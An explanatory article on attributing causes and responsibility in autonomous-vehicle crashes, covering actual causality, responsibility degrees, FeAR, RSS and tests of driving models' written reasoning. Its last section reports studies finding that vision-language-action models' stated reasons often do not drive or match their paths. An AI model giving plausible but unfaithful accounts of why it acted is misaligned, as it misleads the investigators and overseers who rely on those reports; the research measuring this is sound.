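Removing one road user at a time fails when two of them have the same effect. Suppose a second van stands beside the first in the invented crash, and either van alone hides the pedestrian until the ego vehicle is 20 m away. If an investigator deletes van 1, van 2 still blocks the view and the ego vehicle still hits the pedestrian at 9.1 m/s. Deleting only van 2 gives the same result, so neither van seems to matter. But with both vans gone, the pedestrian is visible from 32 m and the ego vehicle stops in time.

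### Sixteen versions of the crash

The investigator therefore has to remove vehicles in groups. The pedestrian stays in every version, because without one there is no crash to explain. The car behind, the car alongside and the two vans can each be present or absent, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible scenes. The ego vehicle hits the pedestrian only in the three scenes that contain both cars and at least one van.

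To find a *sufficient set*, the investigator starts with an empty street and adds things until the crash happens. The car behind, the car alongside and van 1 are enough. None of them can be left out: without the car behind, the ego vehicle brakes earlier; without the car alongside, it swerves; and without a van, it sees the pedestrian sooner. Van 2 can take the place of van 1, so there are two sufficient sets:

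- car behind, car alongside, van 1
- car behind, car alongside, van 2

To find a *necessary set*, the investigator starts with the full scene and takes things away until the crash no longer happens. There are three:

- car behind
- car alongside
- van 1 and van 2 together

"Smallest" in these definitions means that no member of the set can be dropped. The pair of vans qualifies because removing both would have prevented the crash and removing just one would not, even though removing a single car would also have prevented it.

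### What counts as an actual cause

The theory behind these sets is *actual causality*, which concerns the causes of one particular event. "Parked vans endanger pedestrians" is a general causal claim, while "these vans contributed to this crash" is a claim about actual causality. David Lewis's simple counterfactual test can miss such causes. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a forest. One match would have been enough, so the fire would still have happened if only one of them had dropped a match, and the test absurdly implies that neither caused it. The test fails for the two vans in the same way, because either van alone would have been enough for the crash.

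Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use a definition that avoids this result. Something is a cause if the outcome would have depended on it after some change to the other facts. If van 2 had not been there, van 1 would have decided whether the ego vehicle hit the pedestrian, so van 1 is a cause. The same reasoning makes van 2 a cause. The full definition has three conditions:

- The cause and the outcome both happened.
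- Under some setting of the other variables, changing the cause changes the outcome. If the cause stays as it was, the outcome must still happen under that setting, even when any of the variables linking the two go back to their actual values.
- The cause contains nothing superfluous.

The clause about linking variables deals with *preemption*, where one cause acts before a backup can. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits it first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown, but it never hit it. With that fact held fixed, Billy's throw does not break the bottle, so it is not a cause.

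Preemption can also happen inside driving software. Suppose the planner also has a wet-road rule that adds 0.8 s to the delay, but applies it only when there is no car close behind. On a wet day, removing the car behind would not make the braking earlier, because the wet-road rule would then apply. The car behind was still the reason for the delay. An investigator can show this only with a causal model that includes a variable for which rule the planner applied. A model that includes only the road users, the weather and the outcome would represent the car behind and the wet road as equal causes, like the two vans.

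### The formal definitions

Yaacov and colleagues define the two kinds of set for a system that an engineer can run in a simulator without knowing its inner workings. Each removable object in the scene has a variable that equals 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is absent. The variable O equals 1 if a rerun ends in the same failure as the original run and 0 otherwise. M is the causal model, u₀ is the scene with every removable object absent, and u₁ is the original scene.

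- S is a sufficient set if (M, u₀) ⊨ [S ← 1](O = 1), and no smaller part of S has this property.
- N is a necessary set if (M, u₁) ⊨ [N ← 0](O = 0), and no smaller part of N has this property.

The square brackets contain the change the engineer makes, and the symbol ⊨ means that what follows is true in the given scene. The first line therefore means that adding S to the empty scene reproduces the failure.

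The explanation of a crash depends on which crashes count as "the same failure". Elimelech and colleagues give the example of a car that hits an obstacle and, once that obstacle is removed, hits a different one. If every crash counted as the same failure, the method would explain the wrong event, but if only crashes with an identical path counted, any slight change would produce a new event and nothing would explain the original crash. They choose a definition between these two, classifying crashes by the obstacle the car hit. They also exclude obstacles that the car had not observed before the crash, since those cannot have influenced it.

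With this choice, a set can count as necessary even if removing it leads to a different crash. Suppose that without the car alongside, the ego vehicle swerves around the pedestrian and hits a cyclist. The original failure doesn't occur, so O = 0 and the car alongside still counts as a necessary set. Anyone who uses a necessary set to argue that a crash was preventable should also report what happened in the rerun.

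### Reproducing a failure and preventing it

Engineers who want to reproduce a failure need a sufficient set. They can keep the two cars and van 1, vary the rest of the street, and collect more crashes of the same kind, which is most useful when the failure is rare. They still have to run each new scene to check that the crash still happens, because the definition guarantees it only when everything else is absent.

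Prevention requires a necessary set. Nobody can remove traffic from a real street, but each necessary set points to something that could be fixed. The car behind points to the rule that adds 0.8 s. The pair of vans points to the ego vehicle's speed, since at a lower speed it could have stopped despite braking late. For the car alongside, the fix could be to keep an escape route open when passing parked vehicles, though this is harder in heavy traffic.

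A sufficient set of causes is not always necessary, because removing all or part of it may leave another set that still produces the failure. A set can also be necessary without being sufficient, like the car behind in the invented crash, which cannot reproduce the crash alone.

Yaacov and colleagues show both problems in a simulated crash on an obstacle course. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 alone reproduced the crash, and so did 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 therefore did not prevent the crash. Removing 1 and 3 together did, although those two could not cause it on their own.

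A complete list of sufficient sets would be more informative. In the invented case, every necessary set includes at least one member of each sufficient set, so an engineer could work out one list from the other. This works only if adding an object never prevents the crash, but on real roads it often might. A slow lorry in front could hold the ego vehicle to 9 m/s, and at that speed the ego vehicle would stop for the pedestrian even after waiting 1.3 s. Compiling the complete list would also take about as many simulations as testing the removals directly.

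### Finding the sets in larger scenes

Four objects need at most 16 runs, but each additional object doubles the number, and 15 objects make 32,768 combinations. Yaacov and colleagues reduce the work with an algorithm that makes a rough guess at which objects matter:

1. Remove random groups of objects, rerun the scene each time, and note which removals prevented the original crash. The researchers used 50 such runs.
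2. Score each object by the smallest successful group it belonged to: 1 if removing it alone was enough, 1/2 if it belonged to a pair, and so on.
3. Starting with the full scene, remove the highest-scoring object, then the top two, then the top three, until the crash no longer happens.
4. Search within that group for a smaller one that also works.

A bad guess in the first two steps only slows the search. The algorithm will still find a necessary set as long as removing all the removable objects prevents the crash.

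The researchers tested the algorithm on neural-network drivers in two simulators, the simple LiteRacer and the more realistic MetaDrive. They used 15 track designs with 100 crashes on each, and 15 to 19 obstacles per scene. They never removed the obstacle the car hit, since that would trivially prevent the crash. The algorithm needed fewer runs than an exhaustive search on every track and with every number of obstacles, but the size of the reduction varied widely. On one LiteRacer track with 18 obstacles, it cut the number of runs from 301 to 76. On MetaDrive's curved track with 19 obstacles, it cut the number only from 340 to 324.

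The researchers also used necessary sets to generate counterfactuals, which are similar scenes where the original crash did not happen. Of the 400 runs allowed, the method used a third to find necessary sets and the rest to move the obstacles in those sets. They compared it with random search and with DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from past successes and failures. In LiteRacer, the new method and random search succeeded every time, while DeCaF sometimes failed. In MetaDrive, no method always succeeded, but the new one had the highest success rate in every setting.

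Random search is therefore good enough for an engineer who only wants to know whether some change would have prevented a crash in a simple scene. The necessary sets mainly help to find a smaller change. On MetaDrive's mixed track with 19 obstacles, the new method's counterfactuals were on average 0.13 units from the original scene, compared with 0.22 for DeCaF and 0.29 for random search. The new method's were also the closest in nearly every other setting. It needed little extra time. On the curved track with 19 obstacles, it took 15 minutes, compared with 13 for random search and 21 for DeCaF.

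In their earlier work, Elimelech and colleagues studied 32 LiteRacer crashes and looked only for sufficient sets. The typical sufficient set had two or three obstacles, even when the track had 15. The table gives the median number of runs needed to find a sufficient set. The guided search in the table first used 200 runs to score the obstacles.

| Obstacles on the track | Exhaustive search | Guided search |
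|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 399 |

The guided search found sets as small as those from the exhaustive search in every case, but it saved effort only in the larger scenes. Most disputed crashes involve only a few road users who could plausibly have mattered, so an investigator may as well try every combination, which also produces the complete list of sets rather than just one.

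Several of the method's assumptions are hard to satisfy on a real road. It assumes that obstacles do not move and that removing one has no effect on the others, whereas real drivers react. It also assumes that the same scene always produces the same result. If a planner samples its plans at random, the investigator would have to decide how often the crash must recur to count as reproduced.

The restriction to presence or absence is more serious. A necessary set can include the car behind, but not the fact that it was only 10 m back. Road layout and other fixed features of the scene also never appear in a set. In the invented case, every set would omit the planner's 0.8 s rule, which is the one thing the manufacturer can change. An engineer can get around this by treating the rule as another object and running the scene with and without it. The rule would then be a necessary set on its own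 and would join both sufficient sets.

### How much did each one contribute?

People often want to know which cause mattered most. Chockler and Halpern measure how much a cause mattered by counting how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If that number is k, the *degree of responsibility* is 1/(k + 1).

They explain the measure with elections. If a candidate wins 6–5, any supporter could have changed the result by switching sides, so k is 0 and each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch before one vote is decisive, so k is 5 and each supporter has a degree of 1/6. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

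In the invented crash, the car behind and the car alongside each have a degree of responsibility of 1, because removing either one prevents the collision. Removing van 1 makes a difference only if van 2 is also removed, and vice versa, so each van has a degree of 1/2. With ten vans in a row, each able to hide the pedestrian, the figure would be 1/10. Yaacov and colleagues express the same idea as 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary set that contains the object.

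These degrees are not shares of a whole, so they need not add up to 1. The four in the invented crash add up to 3, and an insurer who used them to divide a bill would collect three times the damages. Du and Chen (2026) propose *Audita*, a system for auditing accidents among teams of robots. They base its scores on this measure and also note that the scores are not shares.

Chockler and Halpern's *degree of blame* is a related quantity that depends on what someone knew beforehand. Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. Each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10, because each had a 1/10 chance of having the live bullet.

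The degree of blame is the sum of each possible degree of responsibility multiplied by its probability. Suppose the driver of van 1 should have expected a 2% chance of a crash in which only that van hid a pedestrian, and a 1% chance of one in which both vans did. The degree of blame is 0.02 × 1 + 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.025. The calculation uses the probabilities the driver should have expected, because a driver who gave no thought to pedestrians would otherwise have no blame. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same problem with a doctor who did not know about a drug's side effects but should have.

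### Counting the safe moves a driver took away

A driver can affect others without causing a collision, and can do so to a greater or lesser extent. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, proposed a measure for this, known as FeAR. It is the proportion of another road user's safe moves that a driver took away:

FeAR = (safe moves if the driver had acted as expected − safe moves in fact) / safe moves if the driver had acted as expected

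A positive score means the driver restricted the other person, and a score of 1 means the driver left them no safe move. A negative score means the driver gave them more room than expected. The comparison is with an expected action because nobody on a road can do nothing, since even a driver who stops is in somebody's way.

For example, suppose an engineer gives the ego vehicle in the invented crash a list of ten possible manoeuvres. Eight of them would have avoided a collision if the car alongside had hung back, but six avoid one with that car where it actually was. The score for the car alongside is (8 − 6) / 8 = 0.25.

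The 2023 version works on a grid, where each road user chooses from 17 moves. Real drivers can steer and brake by any amount, so *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list of moves with a range of accelerations in every direction. The method divides this range into small cells, discards any cell containing an action that would lead to a collision, and adds up the remaining area. In one example, a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and the pedestrian slows down. The robot scores 0.3 because it removed 30% of the pedestrian's options. The pedestrian scores −0.1 for giving the robot more room.

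In one of the less intuitive results, a road user on a crossing path with another scored 0.1 for slowing down and −0.2 for speeding up, because speeding up cleared the way sooner. People tend to blame whoever accelerated, so these scores may help investigators check witnesses' impressions.

FeAR is a poor measure of the vans' responsibility, though. It counts the moves that would avoid a collision, even if the driver couldn't tell which ones they were, and the 2023 paper explicitly assumes perfect information. The vans blocked the ego vehicle's view of the pedestrian, but if they were expected to stay parked, they took away none of its moves, so both score zero.

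The individual score has the same problem as removing one road user at a time. Suppose two oncoming cars each block the same three of the ego vehicle's eight safe moves. If either car had acted as expected, the other would still have blocked all three, so each scores (5 − 5) / 5 = 0. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) solves this by changing the actions of a whole group at once. The two cars together score (8 − 5) / 8, or about 0.38.

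The method's top tier contains every road user who has an effect alone, plus the smallest groups whose members have an effect only together. Lower tiers contain road users who make a difference only in combination with those above them. In a simulated scene, a robot crossed the paths of seven pedestrians. It restricted three of them according to individual scores, but contributed to restricting all seven according to the group method.

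The usual way to divide a joint effect is the Shapley value, which averages what each member adds across all possible groupings. In the robot scene, the tiers and the Shapley values produced very similar rankings, and the tiers may need fewer calculations. The group method has so far been tested only on a grid, with road users who did not respond to one another and were all expected to stand still. The scores depend on that expectation, which is a strange one for cars on a road.

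### Causal responsibility is not fault

None of these measures shows that anyone did anything wrong. Du and Chen separate causation from wrongdoing by reporting four findings: what duty someone had, whether they breached it, whether the breach affected the outcome, and what harm followed. A person can breach a duty without affecting the outcome, and someone who breached no duty can still affect it.

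Suppose that in the invented crash, van 1 is parked legally, van 2 is parked illegally, and the driver alongside is using a phone but keeping a steady speed.

| | Degree of responsibility | Possible breach |
|---|---|---|
| Car behind | 1 | Following too closely |
| Car alongside | 1 | Phone use, which changed nothing |
| Van 1 | 1/2 | None |
| Van 2 | 1/2 | Illegal parking |
| Planner's 0.8 s rule | 1 | Delaying braking for a pedestrian |

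The driver alongside has the maximum causal score and broke a rule, but that breach had no effect on the crash. The driver of van 2 could truthfully say that parking legally elsewhere would not have saved the pedestrian. Tort law has a test for such cases, known as NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set). Van 2 meets it because it belongs to a sufficient set that would not be sufficient without it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares this test with the formal definition of actual cause. Du and Chen prove that the NESS test and their method agree in models where adding a cause can never prevent the harm.

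### Rules that assign fault

To get from causes to fault, somebody has to say how people ought to drive. The best-known attempt to do this in mathematics is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driving-technology company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, present it as an interpretation of the legal duty of care. It starts from five rules:

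- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Give right of way, and do not take it.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.

RSS turns the first of these into a minimum following distance:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w the speed of the car in front. The driver behind takes ρ seconds to respond, accelerates at no more than a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The car in front brakes at no more than B. If the gap is shorter than d, the situation is dangerous, and the driver behind must brake within ρ seconds. If the cars then collide, whoever failed to respond properly is responsible.

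Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule will never hit the one in front, provided the front car brakes no harder than B and does not reverse. A collision can happen only after the gap becomes unsafe, and the formula leaves just enough room to stop from that moment. They argue that regulators should choose the values, because these determine what drivers may assume about one another. If B were unlimited, every car would have to assume that the one in front could stop instantly, and traffic would barely move.

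The choice of values can reverse the verdict on the driver behind the ego vehicle. Suppose that driver was 10 m back, with both cars doing 12 m/s. If the response time is 1 s, a is 2 m/s², b is 5 m/s² and B is 7 m/s², the minimum distance is 12 + 1 + 19.6 − 10.3, or about 22 m, so the driver was following too closely. With a response time of 0.7 s, no acceleration and braking of 7 m/s² by both cars, the minimum is 8.4 m, so the driver was not at fault for following at 10 m.

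The planner's delay looks bad under both sets of values. Under the first, the driver behind might have hit the ego vehicle if it had braked promptly, but that driver would have been responsible. Under the second, the ego vehicle could have braked promptly without being hit. If "causing" a crash means being responsible for it, the last of the five rules required the ego vehicle to brake for the pedestrian.

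That step relies on an interpretation of the rule, and RSS offers less mathematical certainty about responsibility than about safety. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a study of RSS's logical foundations, notes that the principles of responsibility are not formally defined. The study can prove that a proper response avoids a collision, but it argues only informally that the response also satisfies those principles. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the boundary RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as fundamentally social, because it depends on what a society accepts.

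For a set of driving scenarios, IEEE 2846 specifies the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a safety model must take into account. IEEE (2022) lists the standard as active, with a 2025 amendment. RSS's limit on how hard the car in front will brake is an assumption of this kind. The standard does not assign fault, but investigators can use it as a benchmark. If another driver behaved in a way the model should have allowed for, the developer cannot easily call that behaviour unforeseeable. A companion document, IEEE (2024), gives guidance on choosing and checking values for the assumptions.

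According to IEEE's working group, IEEE 2846 does not cover prediction and perception errors. A developer could therefore make every assumption the standard requires about following drivers and still have software that wrongly forecasts a rear-end collision. Compliance would be weak evidence that the ego vehicle was right to wait.

### Are causal scores any more neutral?

FeAR scores already depend on judgements about how drivers should behave, although researchers sometimes present causal measures as an objective basis for judging fault. In the invented crash, the car alongside scored 0.25 because the calculation took hanging back as the norm. If the norm is instead that drivers keep a steady speed in their own lane, this driver followed it exactly, and the score is 0.

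The 2023 paper includes an even clearer case, in which one road user moves one step towards another, who is left with five safe moves. If the norm is to stay put, the second road user would have had six safe moves, so the score is (6 − 5) / 6, or 0.17, and the step is an imposition. If the norm is to move two steps, they would have had four, so the score is (4 − 5) / 4, or −0.25, and the same step is a courtesy.

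George and colleagues acknowledge this. They call the expected action a "move de rigueur" and suggest that RSS could supply it. They prefer their score to RSS's results because a driver can count as responsible under RSS for departing from the proper response even when the departure helped someone. That is a reasonable advantage, but the score is no more neutral than the rules that define the expected action.

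Norms also affect the degree of responsibility, though less obviously, by influencing which changes to the facts count as reasonable. In the rock-throwing example, Suzy's degree is 1 if the model allows a situation in which Billy throws accurately and still misses, and 1/2 if it excludes that as unrealistic. Halpern also reviews a version of the theory that accounts for normality, because normality influences people's judgements of cause. As with any causal model, any factor the manufacturer leaves off the list, such as its own planner's rule, gets no score.

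The objection applies much less to the individual reruns. The software brakes at 0.5 s when the car behind is deleted, whether or not that driver had a right to be there. An investigator can therefore report the reruns and the sets as findings about the software, along with a list of what was tested. An investigator who reports a FeAR score also needs to state its expected action, and preferably give a second score under the norm that the other side would choose.

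## Checking whether the car's stated reasons drove its actions

Some newer driving models, called *vision-language-action models*, write out a reason for each manoeuvre. They are neural networks that take in camera images and produce both a planned path and text, called a reasoning trace, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." If these reasons were always true, an investigator could skip most of the reruns described above.

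A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any manoeuvre, whether or not that reason affected the car's path. A file of such reasons, each with a time and a path attached, still looks like the log of reasons that IEEE 7001 specifies at level 4. It is in plain language, names the road user and, like attention weights, needs no extra runs.

Models differ in how their text connects to the path. AutoVLA writes its text and then its path as one sequence, so the text is part of the input used to generate the path. Nvidia's Alpamayo models write a single sentence, and a separate module then generates the path. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) explains that this module reads everything the reasoning module has stored, which includes information from the images as well as the sentence. It can therefore produce a path without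 relying on the sentence. Wagner, Taş and colleagues point out in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) that OneVL's text cannot affect its path, because an extra component writes the text after the model has formed the internal signals that set the path.

Suppose a model like this had been driving in the invented crash, and its trace 0.5 s after the pedestrian appeared was "hold speed because a car is close behind". An investigator would need to check that the action depended on the stated reason, so that different text would have led to different driving. They would also need to check that the reason depended on what was happening on the road, so that the text would not have mentioned a car if the road behind had been clear.

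A trace can describe the street correctly and still misstate why the software acted, or the reverse. Suppose a trace says the car held its speed because there was another car behind it. If the model held its speed because it detected a car that wasn't there, the trace is wrong about the street but gives the software's actual reason, and it would lead an engineer to the defect. If the car behind was real but the model held its speed because it had not yet detected the pedestrian, the trace is right about the street but gives the wrong reason for the action, as the false log entry did for the hypothetical car with the slow detector.

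### Editing the reason while the scene stays the same

In October 2026 a team at the South Korean university KAIST ran both checks on four models with publicly released weights: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* used 799 scenes from a dataset called DriveLM and 349 from Nvidia's PhysicalAI-AV, with three random seeds. The test of whether the path depends on the text has four steps:

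1. Run the model on a scene and keep its text and path. Feed the unedited text back in, to check that the method of inserting text works.
2. Change the text, keep the images, speed history and random seed the same, and generate a new path. Measure the average distance between the new path and the original.
3. Repeat this with a paraphrase that keeps the meaning, and subtract the distance that the paraphrase moved the path. What remains is the effect of changing more than the wording.
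4. Blank the camera images, measure how far that moves the path, and express the result of step 3 as a percentage of it.

For example, if an edit moves the path by 0.9 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m, the edit's own effect is 0.6 m. If blanking the cameras moves the path by 3 m, the score is 0.6/3, or 20%.

The researchers made five kinds of edit. Two removed the content, by deleting the text or replacing it with punctuation of the same length. The other three changed the stated decision. A language model rewrote it (for example, turning "nudge left" into "nudge right"), a template negated it, or the researchers pasted in a decision from another scene. A second language model classified the decisions to check that the rewritten and negated ones had changed.

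The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras, calculated from the published distances.

| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Punctuation only | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Effect of blanking cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% | 2.37 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% | 2.58 m |
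| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA and ORION responded mainly to the presence of text and much less to its meaning. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. Alpamayo-R1 responded to rewritten decisions but barely to the other two changes in content. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded clearly to all three changes in content.

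The percentages make the effect on Alpamayo-1.5 look smaller than it is. Rewriting the decision moved its path by an average of 0.64 m and the end point by 2.09 m, about the width of a car. Blanking every camera is also an extreme comparison, and its effect depends on the model. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites earlier work in which planners hardly changed their paths when the images were badly corrupted but responded strongly to changes in the car's recorded speed. Blanking the cameras of such a planner would have little effect, so even a weak influence from the text would produce a high percentage. Reports of this test should therefore give the distances as well.

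Distance also doesn't show which way a path moved. If a path moves 0.64 m when "nudge left" is changed to "nudge right", it may have moved to the right or may just have become less steady.

The 0% for deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text may be consistent with its other scores, even though they seem to conflict. As with the two parked vans, there may be a backup, because the images may be enough to produce the path without the text even if contradictory text can still change it. In that case, the original sentence was not necessary for the path but could have contributed to it.

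All three changes of content affect the manoeuvre, and often the reason as well. They can show that the path depends on "nudge left", but not that it depends on "due to the stopped truck". This also limits their use for explanations, because an investigator usually knows what the car did and wants to know why.

### Removing the named object from the images

To test whether a model's stated reason changes when the scene does, the KAIST researchers erased the object the model had named from every camera image. They had five people rate the results of three editing tools and chose the highest-rated, ObjectClear. It averaged 4.61 out of 5, partly because it also removes shadows and reflections, which could otherwise reveal the missing object. The researchers made edited scenes for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA. They left out ORION, which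 they tested only on DriveLM, where few scenes had a single suitable object.

Each model then wrote a new reason and planned a new path. No model treated the erased object as still present or relevant in its new reason. This result is encouraging, but the test is fairly easy, since any model that describes its images competently would stop mentioning a truck that had been erased.

The new path did not always match the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason for nudging right was a stopped truck on the left. With the truck gone, the explanation changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path stayed almost the same. The researchers found such cases by inspection and did not report how common they were.

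### Agreement between text and path is not enough

The KAIST researchers also compared the unedited text with the unedited path. For scenes where a model's text described a move to the left or right, they checked which side its path ended on.

| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Share | Median distance between "left" and "right" end points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% | 7.06 m |
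| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% | Not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% | 0.01 m |

ORION stated a direction too rarely for a useful result.

AutoVLA almost always went the way its text indicated, yet reversing the text hardly changed its path. One likely explanation is that the driving instruction AutoVLA also receives influenced both. An instruction to turn left, for example, could produce both the text about turning left and the left turn. A check that only compares the text with the path would pass AutoVLA, even though the text had little influence on the path.

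The figure of 71 out of 155 for Alpamayo 1.5 needs more care because the test measures left and right from the car's initial heading. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) shows how this can go wrong on a bend. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 gave a rubbish bin as its reason for nudging left, and its path ended 6.58 m to the right. But the lane curved right, and relative to the lane's centre the car moved from 0.96 m right to 0.54 m left, as the text described. The KAIST test would count this as a contradiction.

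Small nudges are especially easy to misjudge in this way. AutoVLA's paths ended so far apart that many were probably full turns, where a bend in the road matters less. The result for Alpamayo-1.5 is therefore good evidence that its stated direction does not predict where the car ends up, but weak evidence that the car's path contradicted its text in the other 84 scenes. Yu and colleagues judged paths by eye, with the road in view, and found that 74 of 100 matched the text. They used only traces they had already judged sound, and they counted all kinds of manoeuvre.

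Other models also often plan paths that don't match what they write. Wagner and colleagues tested ten models on unusual scenes such as roadworks and accidents, comparing the steering and acceleration described in the text with those in the path. All the described actions matched the path in only 3% to 50% of scenes, depending on the model. The newer Alpamayo 2 planned the best paths of the ten, but its text and path fully matched in just 14% of scenes. The score is strict because one mismatch among four described actions makes the whole scene count as inconsistent.

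### Two different results for Alpamayo-1.5

A month before the KAIST paper, *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reported that Alpamayo-1.5's text had no measurable influence on its path. The experiment used one scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light at an open junction. The researchers replaced the model's own text with five alternatives in turn: a pedestrian is approaching, the light has turned red, accelerate, turn left, and turn right. If the path depended on the text, the five paths should have spread out.

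Alpamayo-1.5's paths stayed bunched together even when the researchers hid both the images and the record of the car's recent movement, leaving only the text. OpenREAD, another driving model, also ignored the text while it had images, but its paths began to spread once the images were hidden.

Differences between the two experiments could explain most of the disagreement. KAIST averaged over hundreds of scenes, and an average shift of about 0.6 m is compatible with no shift in many of them. A clear green light at an empty junction may be one of those scenes, because the text may have little effect when the images already make the right action clear. KAIST also edited the model's own sentences and calculated distances, whereas Chembu and colleagues inserted new rationales and judged the spread from plotted paths.

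None of this easily explains why the paths stayed bunched when the text was the only input left, since a model that responds to text at all should have responded then. The inserted text may never have properly reached the module that generates the path. OpenREAD's response shows that the method worked on that model, but there is no comparable evidence for Alpamayo-1.5.

According to Yu and colleagues, a third study, VLADriveBench, changed the text while the models drove in a simulator. It found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning affects its actions and ORION's does not, which fits the KAIST results. Overall, the text seems able to influence Alpamayo 1.5's path, but not strongly or in every scene. The result from a single junction does not support a general claim about the model.

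*CausalDriveBench* also includes a much larger test, with 7,285 questions about what affects the ego vehicle and 1,000 paths for altered scenes. Across 13 models, accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with accuracy in planning paths. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% of the questions correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing, although answers in an unreadable format counted as wrong. These results show that skill at explaining a scene can be separate from skill at driving through it, but they don't show whether a particular explanation was true.

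Wagner and colleagues hid the text from the module that generates the path, and the driving scores of Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 rose very slightly. When they instead made the text increasingly random until it was nonsense, driving quality fell much less than agreement with the text did. Both results suggest that these models can drive without a sensible stated reason. But the score measures only how good a path is, so it might not reflect a change from one acceptable path to another.

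### Attempts to make the reasons true

Developers have mostly tried to make a car's stated reasons match its actions by rewarding models during training when the text and path agree. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (July 2026), Foutter, Cercola and colleagues argue that this is necessary but not sufficient. They first compared Alpamayo models on 200 examples before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good outputs. The paths often improved while the written reasons stayed the same or got worse.

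Their remedy is a second model, called Pinocchio, which checks five links in each output:

- from the images to the description of the scene
- from the description to the justification
- from the justification to the stated manoeuvre
- from the stated manoeuvre to the path
- from the justification directly to the path

Checking the last link catches paths that fit the stated manoeuvre but not the reason given for it. Pinocchio was trained on examples labelled by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of human judges in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. During training, the driving model received a higher reward when Pinocchio rated the links as consistent.

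On about 20,000 German driving scenes, all five links held in 61.4% of outputs, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths and 57.5% for one rewarded by a general-purpose AI judge. The average path error was 4.32 m, slightly higher than the 4.17 m with the path-only reward. Because Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training examples and scored the final results, some of the improvement may come from learning what Gemini rates highly.

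Foutter and colleagues also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model responded correctly, and for the reason it gave, in 7.6% of them (about five scenes), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5. A difference of about two scenes is weak evidence that consistent reasons make a car safer in emergencies.

They prove that a faithful model must pass a perfect version of the five checks, but a model that passes need not be faithful. Such a model could choose a path directly from the images and then write five consistent steps that lead to it. Training for consistency could even make an untrue explanation harder to spot by removing the contradictions that would reveal it.

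*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead took the reasons from rule-based planners. These planners decide by checking rules and comparing options, so their internal records contain the reasons for their decisions. The researchers ran three such planners in simulation and saved their paths and records. One keeps a safe gap to the car in front, one adds rules for changing lanes, and one scores several candidate paths. A program turned each record into text covering the scene, the active constraint, the options and the decision. The dataset covers 520 simulated scenarios, and the researchers trained a language model on 70% of them to produce the same text and path from camera images.

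The resulting traces are unusually specific. In one example, a red light is 11.6 m ahead and the car needs 12.9 m to stop safely, so it brakes at 0.28 m/s². Unlike "slow down for the light", this trace gives distances that an investigator can compare with the sensor log.

Training on detailed reasons also brought the model's paths closer to the targets, which were the planners' own paths. With three cameras, the average error over three seconds fell from 0.47 m to 0.26 m, and the share of paths that missed the target by too much fell from 8.30% to 6.40%. With eight cameras, the error fell from 0.54 m to 0.26 m and the share of misses from 10.13% to 5.99%. These figures measure how accurately the model copied the planners, not how safely it drove.

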